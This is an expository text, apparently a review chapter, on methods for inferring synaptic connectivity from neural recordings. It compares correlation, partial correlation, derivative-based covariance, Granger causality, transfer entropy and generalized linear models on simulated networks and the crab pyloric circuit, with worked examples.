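Inverting a covariance matrix to get partial correlations also amplifies the noise in the matrix. *Discordant attributes* notes that partial correlation needs more observations than there are recorded regions and gives less stable estimates than ordinary correlation. Penalizing weak links helps, and partly reduces the marrying-parents error.

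Correlation and partial correlation err on different circuits, so it makes sense to combine them. In both examples, keeping only pairs for which both are nonzero would retain the real connections and reject the false one. The combination can also show direction. In the second circuit, A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and two connections can produce this pattern only if both point to C. *From correlation to causation* uses an estimator of this general kind. It takes only covariances measured at the same instant and favours wirings with a small total weight, which is enough to estimate directed connections when the wiring is sparse.

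### A comparison on simulated spikes

Kadirvelu, Hayashi and Nasuto (2017), in *Inferring structural connectivity using Ising couplings in models of neuronal networks*, compared cross-correlation, partial correlation and an Ising model on simulated networks of 11 to 120 excitatory Izhikevich neurons. In most networks, 20 percent of the possible connections existed. They recorded ten minutes of activity and varied how much of each neuron's input came from the network rather than from private noise, which set the average correlation between neurons. The Ising model is a statistical model with one coupling for each pair of neurons. Fitting adjusts the couplings until the model reproduces how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires in the same ten-millisecond bin.

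The ranking of the three methods depended mainly on the average correlation. At 0.001, cross-correlation and partial correlation were no better than guessing, while the Ising couplings were clearly better. Between 0.01 and 0.03, partial correlation and the Ising couplings performed about equally well. At 0.1 and 0.3, partial correlation was best. This pattern held across firing rates, network sizes and three types of wiring.

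The Ising model's advantage at weak correlations is surprising, because the model is fitted only to firing rates and same-bin coincidences, which are enough to compute an ordinary correlation. The gap probably arises because Kadirvelu and colleagues scored the other two methods by the highest point of each correlation function over a range of time lags, which is mostly noise when the true peak is tiny. Computing the Ising couplings for 60 neurons took hours, compared with minutes for the other methods.

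All three methods did worse in larger networks. Partial correlation also did significantly worse when half of the possible connections existed, which Kadirvelu and colleagues attribute to the marrying-parents effect. A rough count of shared targets is consistent with this explanation. In a random network of 30 neurons with 20 percent of the possible connections present, two neurons share about one target on average. The average rises to about five with 120 neurons, or to about seven with 30 neurons and half of the connections present.

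Two scoring choices affect how far these results generalize. Kadirvelu and colleagues counted a pair as connected if a synapse ran in either direction, so the test did not measure whether the methods could identify a connection's direction. They also ranked pairs by absolute value, so a strongly negative partial correlation counted as a connection, although the networks had no inhibitory synapses. In the linear model, a purely excitatory network can produce a negative partial correlation only through shared targets. Ignoring negative values would have removed many of the resulting errors, so the test probably understates how well partial correlation performs in such networks.

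### Derivative-based covariance

One way to find the direction of a connection is to relate each neuron's activity to how the other neurons' activity is about to change. Suppose the activity follows dx/dt = Wx + noise, where dx/dt is the rate of change of x and the diagonal of W describes how each neuron's activity decays. Multiply both sides by the current activity and average over time. The noise term vanishes, because noise that is only now arriving is unrelated to the current activity. This leaves cov(dx/dt, x) = W × cov(x, x), and therefore

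W = cov(dx/dt, x) × cov(x, x)⁻¹.

This estimator is called dynamic differential covariance, or DDC. The first factor is directed, because the covariance of B's rate of change with A's activity differs from the covariance of A's rate of change with B's activity. The second is the inverse matrix K from partial correlation, which removes indirect influences. Given enough data, DDC recovers the exact wiring in both three-neuron circuits, as long as the activity follows the assumed equation and the experimenter records every neuron.

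In *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*, Laasch, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested DDC on activity that does not follow that equation. They simulated Hopf networks, whose nodes are noisy oscillators that each represent a small patch of tissue, with delays of up to ten milliseconds between nodes. They compared DDC with lagged cross-correlation, which finds the time lag at which two signals match best, infers the direction of the connection from that lag, and takes the correlation coefficient as its strength. In an example with ten nodes and a connection probability of 10 percent, the wiring inferred by lagged cross-correlation had a correlation of 0.97 with the ground truth, compared with 0.52 for DDC, which produced many false connections.

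In linear networks without delays, which match the model DDC assumes, the ranking reversed, and DDC recovered the wiring almost perfectly, even in large and dense networks. In the Hopf networks, lagged cross-correlation did best with delays of 10 milliseconds and DDC did best with delays of 100 milliseconds, both with weak links removed. The oscillators probably explain part of this. Each has a cycle of about 12.5 milliseconds, so a delay of 100 milliseconds spans about eight cycles, and several lags match the signals almost equally well.

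The best method for sparse Hopf networks kept only the connections found by both lagged cross-correlation and DDC. This is close to the rule suggested by the three-neuron circuits, since one method relies on correlation and the other on the inverse covariance matrix.

However, lagged cross-correlation worked well only up to about five inputs per node, and its accuracy dropped rapidly beyond that. The limit was similar in networks of 10, 100 and 250 nodes, so it depends on the number of inputs per node rather than the share of possible connections that exist. Cortical neurons have thousands of inputs, and Laasch and colleagues recommend their method for small, sparse systems such as the nervous systems of worms and jellyfish. They simulated only excitatory connections, so the comparison does not show how either method handles inhibition.

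### Direct synapses at high frequencies

Jittering relies on the fact that a direct synapse acts quickly, while many other influences act slowly. Wakhloo and Mizera derived an estimator from a more exact version of this idea. Their formula for the covariance matrix of a spiking network is

C = GΛG†, where G = (I − V)⁻¹.

Every matrix here depends on frequency. C_ij is the Fourier transform of the cross-correlogram of neurons i and j, which separates the correlogram into fast and slow components. At each frequency, C_ij is a complex number whose size shows how strongly the two neurons fluctuate together and whose angle shows the lag between them. V contains the effective weights. Λ is diagonal and contains the fluctuations that originate in each neuron. The dagger means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates, which reverses the time lags.

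Expanding G as a series in V sorts the correlations by the number of synapses involved:

C = Λ + (VΛ + ΛV†) + (VΛV† + V²Λ + Λ(V†)²) + …

The first bracket contains the direct synapses in both directions. The second contains the two-synapse terms, where VΛV† represents common input and the other two represent chains through an intermediate neuron. Later brackets cover longer paths. No term represents a common target, which matches the zero correlation in the second three-neuron circuit.

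The next step uses the fact that neurons respond weakly to very fast changes in their input. At high frequencies ω, the effective weights shrink in proportion to ω^−p, and for integrate-and-fire neurons with noisy input p is 1.5. The direct terms contain one factor of V, and the two-synapse terms contain two. If the frequency rises fourfold, the direct terms shrink by a factor of 8 and the two-synapse terms by a factor of 64. At high enough frequencies, only the direct terms still matter, and each neuron's Λ is nearly equal to its own C_ii. This gives the estimator:

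C_ij ≃ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*.

The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate. One can measure C_ij, C_ii and C_jj by recording only neurons i and j, without knowing how the network's neurons turn input into spikes. The equation has two unknowns, V_ij and V_ji, which can be separated by timing. A spike takes time to reach its target, so the synapse from j to i and the synapse from i to j affect opposite sides of the correlogram. Wakhloo and Mizera fit a smooth curve to each side, try delays from 0.5 to 6 milliseconds, and keep the best fit. The estimator measures the correlogram's peak near zero lag, but gives less weight to slow effects and corrects for patterns in each neuron's own firing.

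Using all frequencies also helps resolve the ambiguity of covariances measured at a single instant. Wakhloo and Mizera prove that the full, frequency-dependent C determines V uniquely if every synapse acts with a delay, the network is stable, and the fluctuations in Λ are private to each neuron. The proof assumes that every neuron is recorded.

They tested the high-frequency estimator on the 5.6-hour recording. The simulated network had 1,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory, each with about 100 inputs. The recording covered 200 of these neurons, including 50 inhibitory ones. The strength of each connection was the total effect of V over the first ten milliseconds. The correlation between true and inferred strengths was 0.86 for excitatory synapses and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. Inhibition was easier to recover here, unlike in Aertsen and Gerstein's tests, probably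 because the inhibitory synapses were four times as strong and the recording was long. These correlations cannot be converted into precision and recall because they do not show how many absent connections would pass a threshold.

The method needs spike times accurate to a few milliseconds, and Kobayashi and Shinomoto point out that calcium imaging is too slow for this. The frequencies required depend on the network. In tightly balanced networks, where strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel, the theory requires frequencies well above roughly 80 to 170 cycles per second for a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 inputs and the simulation's 20-millisecond membrane time constant. However, Wakhloo and Mizera got accurate results in the test using all frequencies from 8 to 500 cycles per second.

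The proof also requires a stationary, asynchronous state, which restricts the wiring as well as the activity. The wiring can have structure on top of random connections, but the collective activity patterns this structure supports must stay quiet and return to rest after a disturbance. Stable balanced networks of excitatory and inhibitory neurons meet these conditions. Networks with population-wide rhythms or coherent chaos do not, and a ring network that sustains a bump of activity probably does not either.

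The same circuit can meet the conditions with one input and violate them with another, so an experimenter has to check the recorded activity as well as the type of network. Wakhloo and Mizera suspect that their estimator works more widely, as long as the collective patterns change slowly, because high-frequency correlations would then still come mainly from direct synapses. In simulation, they tested it only on an asynchronous network.

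## Granger causality and transfer entropy

Most of the methods in the last section start from neurons that fluctuate together, then use small time differences to guess which one is the sender. Granger causality, which comes from econometrics, is based on prediction instead. Neuron B "Granger-causes" neuron C if B's past improves a forecast of C's activity beyond what C's own past allows. Transfer entropy applies the same idea to probabilities instead of linear forecasts. Both measures have a direction because they use only past activity to predict. But one neuron's activity can predict another's for many reasons other than a synapse between them.

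### Granger causality step by step

To score the connection from B to C, fit two linear models to the recording:

1. Predict C's activity at each time step from C's own activity over the previous few steps, and measure the variance of the errors.
2. Add B's activity over the same previous steps as a predictor, fit again, and measure the variance of the new errors.

The Granger score is the log ratio of the two:

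F = ln(error variance without B / error variance with B).

An extra predictor cannot increase the error on the data used to fit the models, so the score is never negative. It is zero if B's past adds nothing, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if B's past halves the error variance. A significance test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Swapping B and C gives the score for the opposite direction. The score does not distinguish excitation from inhibition, because both kinds of input improve the forecast.

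The analyst has to choose the model order, which is the number of past steps to include. Too few steps will miss a slow synapse, and every additional step adds another coefficient to estimate for each neuron. The analyst also has to choose whether to include the rest of the recorded neurons. Pairwise Granger causality uses only B and C. Conditional Granger causality puts the past of all the other recorded neurons into both models, so it measures only how much B's past improves the prediction of C beyond what those neurons already provide.

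### Two delays and a false synapse

Suppose A drives B after one time step and C after two, and there are no other connections:

A_t = a_t
B_t = A_{t−1} + b_t
C_t = A_{t−2} + c_t

The noises a, b and c are independent, each with variance 1.

C's own past contains A's activity only from three or more steps ago, which does not help predict A_{t−2}. A forecast of C from its own past therefore has an error variance equal to the whole variance of C, 1 + 1 = 2. Adding B's past improves the forecast because B_{t−1} = A_{t−2} + b_{t−1}, a noisy copy of the input that C is about to receive. The best estimate of A_{t−2} is half of B_{t−1}, which leaves an error variance of 0.5. C's own noise adds 1, so the total is 1.5 and the score from B to C is ln(2/1.5) = 0.29, although B has no synapse onto C.

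Conditioning on A removes the false connection. Once the model includes A_{t−2}, the only remaining error is C's private noise, which has variance 1. Adding B does not reduce this error, so the score is ln(1/1) = 0.

| Connection | In the ground truth? | Pairwise score | Score conditioned on the third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | yes | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A to C | yes | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B to C | no | 0.29 | 0 |
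| C to B | no | 0 | 0 |

When a common input A reaches two neurons at different times, a pairwise analysis produces a false one-way connection from the neuron A reaches first to the one it reaches later. A longer recording doesn't help, because the first neuron's past activity does improve the forecast of the second's. Conditioning on A helps only if the experimenter recorded it.

### Why a score is not a synaptic strength

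It is tempting to read a large Granger score as a strong synapse. Suppose the sender's activity has variance s² and reaches the receiver after one step with weight w, and the receiver's own noise has variance n². If the receiver's past reveals nothing about the sender, the score is

F = ln(1 + w²s²/n²).

Doubling the weight therefore has the same effect as doubling the size of the sender's fluctuations or halving the receiver's noise. In the example, increasing the variance of A's noise from 1 to 4 without changing any weights raises the A-to-B score from 0.69 to 1.61. It also raises the false pairwise B-to-C score from 0.29 to 1.02, which is higher than the score of either real connection before the change.

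Regression coefficients don't have this problem. With enough data, the full model of C has a coefficient of 1 on A_{t−2} and 0 on B's past, whatever the noise variances are. In a linear circuit with complete recording, these coefficients are the weights themselves, with their signs. A conditional Granger analysis already estimates them, so it makes more sense to recover W from them than from the scores, which measure how much of the receiver's variability the sender accounts for.

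### Transfer entropy

Transfer entropy from B to C is the amount by which B's present value reduces uncertainty about C's next value, for someone who already knows C's present value. With b and c for the present values and c′ for C's next one, it is

T = Σ p(c′, c, b) × log₂[ p(c′ | c, b) / p(c′ | c) ],

summed over all combinations of values. The result is in bits, and it is zero if B makes no difference to the probabilities. Longer histories can take the place of b and c.

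*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that, for Gaussian signals, the Granger score is exactly twice the transfer entropy if both use natural logarithms. The false score of 0.29 therefore corresponds to a transfer entropy of 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) extends the result to the conditional versions and notes that nonlinear refinements of Granger causality offer no improvement on Gaussian data.

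Synchrony can hide real connections from both measures, as well as create false ones. If the sender and receiver already have correlation ρ at the present moment, the receiver's own state contains part of what the sender could contribute. In a one-step model, this multiplies the term w²s²/n² by 1 − ρ². With a weight and variances of 1, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the Granger score from 0.69 to 0.17. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) studies this reduction and extends it to transfer entropy through the Gaussian equivalence.

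Spike trains are far from Gaussian, so transfer entropy can detect influences that linear Granger causality misses. If B makes C's activity more variable without changing its average, B's past does not improve a linear forecast of C, but it does change the probabilities of C's activity levels. But transfer entropy needs more data. If the analyst sorts activity into three levels and uses two past time bins for each neuron, a pairwise analysis has to estimate probabilities for 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Conditioning on five more neurons raises this to 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million, while an hour of calcium imaging at 50 frames a second contains only 180,000 frames.

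### The crab's pyloric rhythm

The pyloric circuit, part of a cluster of 26 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, is one of the few living circuits whose wiring is known. Its core consists of three units, PD, LP and PY, which fire repeatedly in that order. All the chemical synapses among them are inhibitory. Of the six possible connections between the units, all exist except the one from PY to PD.

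*Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity* (Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues, 2013) follows up on a failed attempt from 2011, when some of the same researchers applied linear Granger causality to this circuit using recordings of 3 to 10 seconds from each of four animals. They smoothed the spikes into firing rates and used models with 400 milliseconds of history, about 40 percent of a cycle. The analysis produced a ring of three connections that followed the firing order: PD to LP, LP to PY, and PY to PD. The PY to PD connection does not exist, but it appeared in all four animals.

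The error comes from the circuit's rhythm. PD has its own pacemaker and fires at a predictable delay after PY, so PY's activity helps forecast PD's next burst without causing it. To check this, the 2011 group wired three Izhikevich neurons in the same pattern but made them fire irregularly, about 2.5 times a second. Granger causality then detected four of the five synapses, narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06), and found no false connections. The method can therefore produce a nearly correct diagram or a badly wrong one for the same wiring, depending on how regularly the neurons fire.

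The group also computed scores for 84 simulated versions of the circuit with widely varying synapses and membrane properties. For each of the five synapses, strength explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the score. The missing connection had a strength of zero in every simulation, but its average score was 0.22 in the 29 networks with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with an abnormal one. Scores from the living circuit were typically around 0.2. They suggested that this happens because a Granger score combines the strength of a synapse with the excitability of the receiving neuron, much as the formula above combines w and n.

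Gerhard and colleagues replied with two changes. They replaced the linear model of firing rates with a GLM, which models the spikes themselves. They also replaced the Granger score with the net area under each fitted coupling filter, the curve that describes how a spike in one neuron changes another's chance of firing over the next 100 milliseconds. Then they tested each change separately, by asking in how many of the four animals the missing connection came out weakest:

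| Model | Granger score | Area under the coupling filter |
|---|---|---|
| Linear firing rates | wrong diagram at every setting tried | 2 of 4 animals |
| Spiking model | 0 of 4 animals | 4 of 4 animals |

The bottom row is the most interesting because both columns use the same fitted model. Every connection was highly significant in that model, including the one that doesn't exist, so the missing connection could be identified from the size of the fitted influence but not by testing whether one neuron's past helps predict another's activity.

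This is good evidence against relying on Granger scores in rhythmic circuits, and weaker evidence that the replacement works in general. A random ranking would put the missing connection last in one animal in six, so its coming last in all four is unlikely to be luck. But the animals share a rhythm, so any bias it introduces would recur in each of them. Three of the inferred synapses came out as strongly inhibitory because the receiving neuron never fired within the time window. A neuron that stays silent because of its place in the rhythm might get the same filter without any synapse. Turning the ranking into a wiring diagram also required knowing roughly how many connections to expect.

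Two drug experiments make the result more convincing. Picrotoxin, which blocks inhibitory synapses in this circuit, reduced the inferred couplings for the five real connections by 85 percent on average. Caesium chloride, which blocks a current within the neurons instead of acting on the synapses, increased them by 450 percent on average. In both cases, the estimate for the missing connection changed about a hundred times less. The second experiment also shows that the filters estimate something closer to the effective weight V than to W.

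### Shared input and changing activity

Unconnected neurons can predict each other's activity because of rhythm or because of a shared change in firing rate. In *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis*, Casile, Faghih and Brown simulated two independent neurons whose firing rates briefly rose and fell on every trial, as they might when an animal prepares to move. A version of Granger causality designed for spikes falsely detected connections in both directions. The model had no other way to account for these rate changes, so it attributed each neuron's change to the other neuron.

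They then simulated 100 random networks of four neurons and six connections, with a bump at a different time for each neuron. The standard method reported a connection in 42 percent of the cases where there was none, though its significance threshold should have allowed about 5 percent. Adding terms for the changing firing rate reduced this to 4.2 percent and lowered the share of correctly detected connections only slightly, from 88 to 85 percent. The correction divides each trial into time windows and relies on the bump recurring at the same time in every trial, so it does not carry over to spontaneous activity, which has no trials to align.

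*On the virtues and limitations of Granger-causal brain connectivity estimate* (Pelle, Piermaria and colleagues, 2026) tested common input at the scale of brain regions. It used neural mass models, in which a few equations describe the average activity of a population of neurons, and had one region drive two others that were not connected to each other. The strength of the common input ranged from 20 to 120. Pairwise Granger causality falsely detected a connection between the two driven regions from 40 upwards, while the conditional version did so only at 100. Conditioning is thus less reliable here than in the three-neuron example, probably because these models are nonlinear and the forecasts are linear.

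In the same simulations, the score between two regions could change even when the connection did not. Pelle and colleagues fixed the coupling between two regions and increased the outside input to one of them. The score from that region to the other was small at first, rose gradually, and then dropped abruptly to zero when the sending region saturated and its activity became almost constant. An experimenter comparing an animal at rest with one performing a task could easily mistake such a change for rewiring. The score also depended on the regions' rhythms. A sixfold increase in the coupling from a region with a fast gamma rhythm to one with a slow theta rhythm raised the pairwise score tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0. The same increase in the coupling from the theta region to the gamma region had only a minor effect.

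Coupling strength also affects how well connections can be inferred from simulated field potentials. In a 2019 test, researchers built three models, each with five interacting networks of spiking neurons, and applied generalized partial directed coherence (GPDC), a relative of Granger causality that works frequency by frequency, to the simulated field potentials. With strong coupling, GPDC found every connection between networks and reported no false ones. When the researchers weakened the coupling or added noise to the signals, its performance ranged from perfect to no better than guessing. GPDC values correlated with coupling strength in these models, unlike the Granger scores in the crab simulations. The two results are compatible because the 84 crab networks also differed in the properties of their neurons.

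### Conditioning on many neurons

All of this is a reason to condition on everything the experimenter has recorded. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) supports this with exact formulas for Gaussian networks shaped as chains, loops and branching trees. In chains and loops, transfer entropy without conditioning identifies exactly the right connections, at least when it looks back a single step. In trees, it infers many connections that don't exist, because one source can reach two neurons after different numbers of steps, as in the example with A, B and C.

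Full conditioning takes a lot of computation in large networks. *Dynamical differential covariance recovers directional network structure in multiscale neural systems* compared several estimators on 200 simulated integrate-and-fire neurons, using their membrane voltages instead of their spikes. Conditional Granger causality was about as accurate as the best versions of DDC, the derivative-based estimator from the previous section. But one run took about 60 hours on a 32-core cluster, because each of the 39,800 ordered pairs of neurons needs its own model comparison.

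Full conditioning also leaves little data for estimating each coefficient. With 100 neurons and ten past steps, each neuron's model has 1,000 coefficients, nearly all of which should be zero in a sparse circuit. In *Evaluation of Granger causality measures for constructing networks from multivariate time series*, Siggiridou, Koutlis and colleagues (2019) ranked many Granger measures on linear and nonlinear simulated systems, with both few and many variables. Measures that first reduce the number of predictors performed best, especially when there were many variables.

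A greedy search is one way to condition on a handful of neurons instead of all of them. For each receiving neuron, the algorithm adds the sender with the highest transfer entropy, then the one with the highest transfer entropy given the first, and so on until no remaining candidate adds a significant amount. This requires many significance tests, which produce more false positives unless the algorithm corrects for the number of tests. In *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019) added such a correction and validated the method on random networks of up to 100 nodes, with linear and nonlinear dynamics. Earlier tests had used networks about a tenth of that size.

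*Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons* applies the greedy search to spike trains, estimating transfer entropy from the intervals between spikes instead of from time bins. This avoids the explosion of combinations described above. The test networks had 50 integrate-and-fire neurons, each with exactly three excitatory and two inhibitory inputs. In the least synchronous network, with 3,000 spikes from each receiving neuron, precision and recall were both nearly 1. Precision fell below 0.9 only when the algorithm reported very few connections. This is probably the best result for transfer entropy on simulated spikes, though the network was small, every neuron was recorded, and each had few inputs.

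More synchrony reduced recall, and all of the loss came from inhibitory connections. In a synchronous network, neurons tend to fire together, so an inhibitory neuron's spikes often come just before its target's, as if it were exciting the target. The inhibition can be detected only after accounting for the excitatory inputs that drive both. A pairwise analysis of the same network could not find most of the connections without also reporting many false ones. Even the most synchronous simulation was far less synchronous than the living cultures analysed in the same work.

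### Why bursts hide the wiring

Cultured neurons tend to fire in network-wide bursts. *Transfer Entropy Reconstruction and Labeling of Neuronal Connections from Simulated Calcium Imaging* (Orlandi, Stetter and colleagues, 2014) describes bursts that last 100 to 200 milliseconds and come about ten seconds apart, with sparse, irregular firing in between. Bursts therefore take up only one or two percent of a recording, but they can dominate its statistics.

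Suppose 1 percent of 50-millisecond windows belong to bursts, and two unconnected neurons each fire with a probability of 0.9 in a burst window and 0.05 in any other. Both fire during bursts in 0.81 percent of all windows (0.01 × 0.81) and outside bursts in 0.25 percent (0.99 × 0.0025). Bursts therefore account for more than three quarters of their coincidences, and the neurons fire together three times as often as their average rates would predict. Every pair in the culture has this excess, whether or not a synapse connects them.

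Spike timing within a burst doesn't help identify direct connections. Just before and during a burst, the network is so excitable that one neuron's spike can set off many others that it does not contact. One neuron's past activity then predicts the future activity of nearly every other neuron, and a direct synapse adds little to the prediction.

In *Model-Free Reconstruction of Excitatory Neuronal Connectivity from Calcium Imaging Signals*, Stetter, Battaglia and colleagues (2012) tested how the accuracy of inferred wiring depends on the network's overall activity. They simulated an hour of activity in a bursting network of excitatory neurons, converted the spikes into calcium signals, and added the blur that scattered light causes between neighbouring cells. They then grouped the time points into seven ranges by the average brightness of the whole culture and inferred the wiring separately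 from each range. They scored each result by its recall at a false positive rate of 10 percent, where guessing would give a recall of 10 percent.

Recall was about 70 percent in the dimmest range, around 45 percent in the next three, much lower in the fifth, and at the level of guessing in the two brightest, which consisted of fully developed bursts. The dimmest range also had about a hundred times as much data as the brightest. When Stetter and colleagues gave every range the same amount, the second range became the best, and the dimmest fell almost to guessing because most of it was camera noise. The bursts were still useless, so a shortage of data does not explain their poor recall. The most informative moments are those with some activity but no burst.

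Generalized transfer entropy makes two changes to the original measure in response:

- It uses only the moments when the culture's average brightness is below a cutoff. The cutoff sits where the bell-shaped bulk of the brightness histogram ends and the long tail of bursts begins, so an experimenter can find it without knowing the wiring.
- It lets the sender's activity in a frame help to predict the receiver's activity in the same frame. A frame lasts about 20 milliseconds, so a spike and its effect often share one.

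Without these changes, transfer entropy did worse than guessing on the simulated calcium signals. With both, recall at the same false positive rate reached 75 percent in randomly placed clusters of neurons and about 60 percent when nearby neurons were more likely to connect. In one network of the second kind, the strongest tenth of pairs contained about 600 real connections and 400 false positives. Ordinary Granger causality with the same two changes did worse, and with scattered light it did no better than guessing.

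Orlandi and colleagues extended the method to networks with inhibitory neurons and found about 80 percent of the connections at a false positive rate of 10 percent. They needed a second recording, with inhibition blocked, to identify which connections were inhibitory. The method also requires enough firing between bursts, and the simulations suggest that weak stimulation of the whole culture could supply it when the neurons are too quiet.

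In a sparse circuit where 1 percent of pairs are connected, 80 percent recall at that false positive rate would mean that only about one in 13 reported connections is real.

The same-frame term also makes it harder to tell which way a connection runs, because two neurons that fire within one frame predict each other equally well. In 85 percent of the cases where Stetter and colleagues correctly detected a one-way connection, they also reported a false one in reverse. A faster camera would probably reduce these errors.

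### Noise, excitation and modularity

Barjuan and colleagues studied the sparse case, using generalized transfer entropy on their 512 Izhikevich neurons. They changed the network's behaviour from one simulation to the next, rather than sorting one recording into quiet and bursting moments, by varying excitatory strength from 2 to 25 and noise level from 1.5 to 5, in the model's units. They also varied average axon length from 0.3 to 3 millimetres, which determines how modular the network is. The share of connections that stay within a module falls from more than half with the shortest axons to 16 percent with the longest.

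The table gives the best values found for each axon length. The loose and strict thresholds are one and three standard deviations above the average score.

| Average axon length | Recall, loose | Recall, strict | Precision, loose | Precision, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

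Precision never exceeded 0.53. Each number is the maximum over all the noise and excitation settings, so the best recall and the best precision in a table row may come from different simulations. An experimenter with a single culture can't choose among dozens of settings by checking against the true wiring, and so should expect lower recall and precision.

Longer axons reduced recall considerably and lowered precision relative to random guessing. Precision itself rose a little, but connection density, which determines the precision of random guessing, rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent. At the strict threshold, the best precision was about 43 times that of random guessing in the most modular networks, but only about 12 times in the least modular ones.

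The effects of noise and excitation depend on each other. With strong noise and weak excitation, neurons fire mostly because of their private noise, so synapses have little effect on their spikes. With weak noise and strong excitation, the whole culture fires in synchrony, and the problem that Stetter and colleagues described returns. The best results lie between these extremes, where stronger excitation is matched by stronger noise. Precision was highest with both at their maximum.

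Barjuan and colleagues tested whether an experimenter could identify this favourable zone by measuring the complexity of the population activity, which is high when the share of neurons firing together takes many different values instead of staying near zero or jumping to one. The zone of highest complexity roughly matched the zone of highest F1 in networks with longer axons, but only weakly in the most modular ones. Complexity is a useful but not sufficient check on a real culture, since an experimenter would have to know how modular the wiring is before trusting it.

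The inferred networks also had too many two-way connections in every condition. In the true networks, between 15 and 26 percent of connections ran both ways. This excess agrees with the false reverse connections in Stetter and colleagues' simulations, and it undermines transfer entropy's main advantage over correlation, which is that it should give the direction of a connection.

Some of the low precision may come from the short recordings, since a neuron firing five times a second produces only 1,000 spikes in 200 seconds. The greedy method needed about 3,000 spikes per neuron to recover a much smaller network almost perfectly, and did so only in the least synchronous condition. Barjuan and colleagues did not vary the recording length, so their results don't show how much of the error would disappear with an hour of data.

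## Fitting spiking models, and training classifiers on simulated spikes

Transfer entropy assumes almost nothing about how neurons turn input into spikes, so it needs a lot of data. Researchers can often use less data if they choose a formula for a neuron's firing rate and find the connection strengths that best explain the recorded spikes. A newer alternative is to train a classifier on simulated neurons, whose connections the experimenter knows, and then apply it to real neurons.

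### The generalized linear model

The generalized linear model (GLM) sets the firing rate of neuron i at time t to

rate_i(t) = exp( b_i + Σ_j Σ_s h_ij(t − s) + k_i × stimulus(t) ).

The second sum runs over neuron j's past spike times s. The bias b_i sets the rate when there is no input. The coupling filter h_ij describes how neuron j's spikes affect neuron i's rate. The last term represents the stimulus shown to the animal, and it drops out when the recording covers only spontaneous activity. Each neuron also has a filter for its own spikes, which is strongly negative at first because a neuron that has just fired cannot fire again immediately.

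Inputs add up inside the exponential, so they multiply the rate. In the simulated GLM network of Zaytsev and colleagues, a spike from an excitatory neuron adds 0.25 to the sum, which multiplies the target's rate by e^0.25, or about 1.28. The effect fades with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A spike from an inhibitory neuron subtracts 1.25, which cuts the rate to 29 percent of what it would otherwise be. At the network's average rate of about four spikes a second, an excitatory neuron has to fire about 45 times to produce one extra spike in its target.

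A filter's sign, size and timing are the evidence for a connection. A bump in the first few milliseconds suggests an excitatory synapse, a dip suggests an inhibitory one, and a flat filter suggests none. Zaytsev and colleagues simplify this by giving every filter the same shape, an exponential decay, and fitting only its height, which produces a matrix of heights to compare with the true wiring. Like other estimates from activity, the heights correspond to the effective weights V rather than W.

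### Maximum likelihood

Fitting the model means finding the biases and filters that make the recorded spikes most probable. For neuron i, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

L_i = Σ_k log rate_i(t_k) − ∫ rate_i(t) dt,

where t_k are the times at which neuron i fired. The sum is large if the model's rate was high whenever the neuron fired. The integral is the number of spikes the model expects over the whole recording, and subtracting it penalizes a model that simply predicts a high rate all the time.

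Each receiving neuron has its own L_i, so fitting a network of 1,000 neurons splits into 1,000 separate problems with about 1,000 unknowns each. Each L_i also has a single peak, so an algorithm that keeps increasing it will reach the maximum from any starting point.

The guarantee of a single peak does not cover the time constant or the transmission delay, which Zaytsev and colleagues chose using held-out spikes. For data from integrate-and-fire neurons with a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds, they chose 10 milliseconds. A fitted time constant is therefore the value that makes the model predict well and may not be a property of the cell.

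### How a joint fit explains away common input

At the peak of L_i, a small change in any weight barely changes L_i. For the weight from neuron B to neuron C, this means that C fires shortly after B exactly as often as the fitted model predicts, given all the other inputs. The fitted weight is nonzero only if the other inputs don't account for how often C fires shortly after B.

Suppose neuron A fires ten times a second and excites neuron B after one millisecond and neuron C after three, with no synapse between B and C. Each spike from A raises each target's rate from 5 to 50 spikes a second for one millisecond. In one hour, C fires exactly two milliseconds after B about 179 times, compared with about 107 times for independent neurons with the same average rates.

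If the model contains only B and C, the fit has to attribute the excess to B, and it gives a synapse that multiplies C's rate by about 1.7. If the model also contains A, it predicts the right number without that synapse. About 1,800 of B's spikes come one millisecond after a spike from A, and C then has a 5 percent chance of firing two milliseconds later, which gives 90 coincidences. For each of B's other 17,820 spikes, the chance that C fires is 0.5 percent, which gives another 89. The total is 179, so the best weight from B to C is zero.

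Jittering fails on this kind of fast common input. The joint fit removes the false connection, but only if the experimenter recorded A.

The joint fit predicts each neuron only from earlier spikes, so it also avoids the marrying-parents error of partial correlation, in which two neurons that excite the same target appear to inhibit each other.

### A thousand neurons for an hour

Before 2015, researchers had fitted GLMs to recordings of at most a couple of hundred neurons. Zaytsev and colleagues fitted one to an hour of activity from all 1,000 neurons of a simulated network. The error rate of 0.73 percent in their matched test corresponds to a recall of about 0.98 and a precision of about 0.97 for excitatory connections. The fit recovered the roughly 40,000 inhibitory connections perfectly.

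This perfect score means that an hour of data is enough to find synapses this strong when the model is right. But in the mismatched test, which had varied neurons and synapses, the same procedure made 2,226 errors on inhibitory connections. Nearly all were false positives, and most assigned an inhibitory output to an excitatory neuron.

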